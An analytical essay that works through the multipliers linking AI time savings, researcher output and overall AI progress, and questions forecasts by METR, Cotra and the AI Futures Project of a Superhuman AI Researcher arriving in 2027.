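Hours are on a ratio scale, so evidence about how much time AI saves avoids the problem of stretched points. But time saved is several steps away from the pace of AI progress, and people often treat the multipliers for those steps as interchangeable.

| Multiplier | What it compares | Reported values |
|---|---|---|
| Faster tasks | Time or volume on particular tasks | 3 (survey), 8 (code at Anthropic) |
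| More research output | Useful work per researcher | 1.4 to 2 (survey), about 12 (Anthropic staff) |
| Faster overall progress | Gains in capability per year from all causes | About 2 |
| Steeper index | Points per year on the AECI | 1.9 |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines regardless of quality. Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed would raise total output by much less. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI cuts that to 5% of the original week, the same work takes 65% of a week and output rises about 1.5-fold.

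Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from the same figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR dispute his conclusion. In a METR (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

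Output needs a careful definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that the company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with staff who had no AI but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. It called a gain that large very unlikely in April. Such a gain would be worth much more than hiring four times as many people, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

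Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's twofold progress to the gain in output it would require. Capability, on her account, grows through training compute and through better algorithms. Compute did not speed up, so the algorithms must have sped up by more than two. If each source had contributed half of the earlier progress, then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *m* = 2

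which gives *m* = 3. If compute had contributed a third, *m* would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

She assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so progress rises with the square root of labor. A two- to threefold speed-up would then require four to nine times as much labor. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the estimate to about ten times.

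Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelvefold, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. That agreement depends on the square root, however. Anthropic's calculation in April implied that doubling the pace of progress requires a fortyfold gain in productivity. By that rule, a twelvefold gain makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The staff reports do not rely on the AECI and are good evidence that AI now helps a great deal, but they cannot show whether overall progress is 1.6 or 2 times as fast.

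The last link, from overall progress to the index, again depends on the scale. If effective compute starts growing by twice as many orders of magnitude a year, the index rises twice as fast only if every order of magnitude adds the same number of points.

### A forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to bring its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The figure combines the twofold acceleration METR reported with its guess that AI causes 80% of that acceleration.

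"80% of an acceleration" can mean two things. One is 80% of the increase over the normal rate, which turns a twofold pace into a factor of 1.8. The other is 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. If the pace is the index's 1.9 instead of 2, the two methods give 1.72 and 1.67. Three of the four results round to 1.7, so the choice of method hardly matters here. For a tenfold acceleration, the two methods would give 8.2 and 6.3.

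The forecasters then estimated when AI will reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Estimated date | Needs an interval scale of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 | Yes |
| Straight line in research taste | July or September 2027 | Yes |
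| Speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Yes |
| Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks AI performs | Late 2027 | No |
| Exponential growth in productivity reported by staff | Mid-2028 | No |

Extending research taste in a straight line assumes that each standard deviation represents the same gain in ability, even beyond the best human researcher. The method based on ECI points makes the same assumption about each point. The remaining two methods avoid a scale of ability, but their data come from ratings and self-reports, and their dates are at least as late as any others in the table. Weighing all of this, every forecaster on the team expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

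The February date has its own weakness. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. The date is based only on the runs that reached that speed-up, so it relies on unusual runs of a model that had just proved wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later. They describe their attempts to find out why the model was wrong as highly preliminary.

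Much also depends on METR's 80% figure. If nostalgebraist is right and AI explains only a fifth of a twofold acceleration, the AI-driven speed-up is a factor of about 1.15 to 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. A speed-up at the lower end of that range would give little reason to move the forecasts to 2027.

Naam objects to such forecasts because of how AI performs on real work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 114 times as long as Google's. The gap is nearly seven doublings, or about two years at METR's latest pace. His data come from Anthropic's rivals, so they do not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, but they are relevant to the forecast because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do the long and poorly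 specified work that the estimate leaves out.
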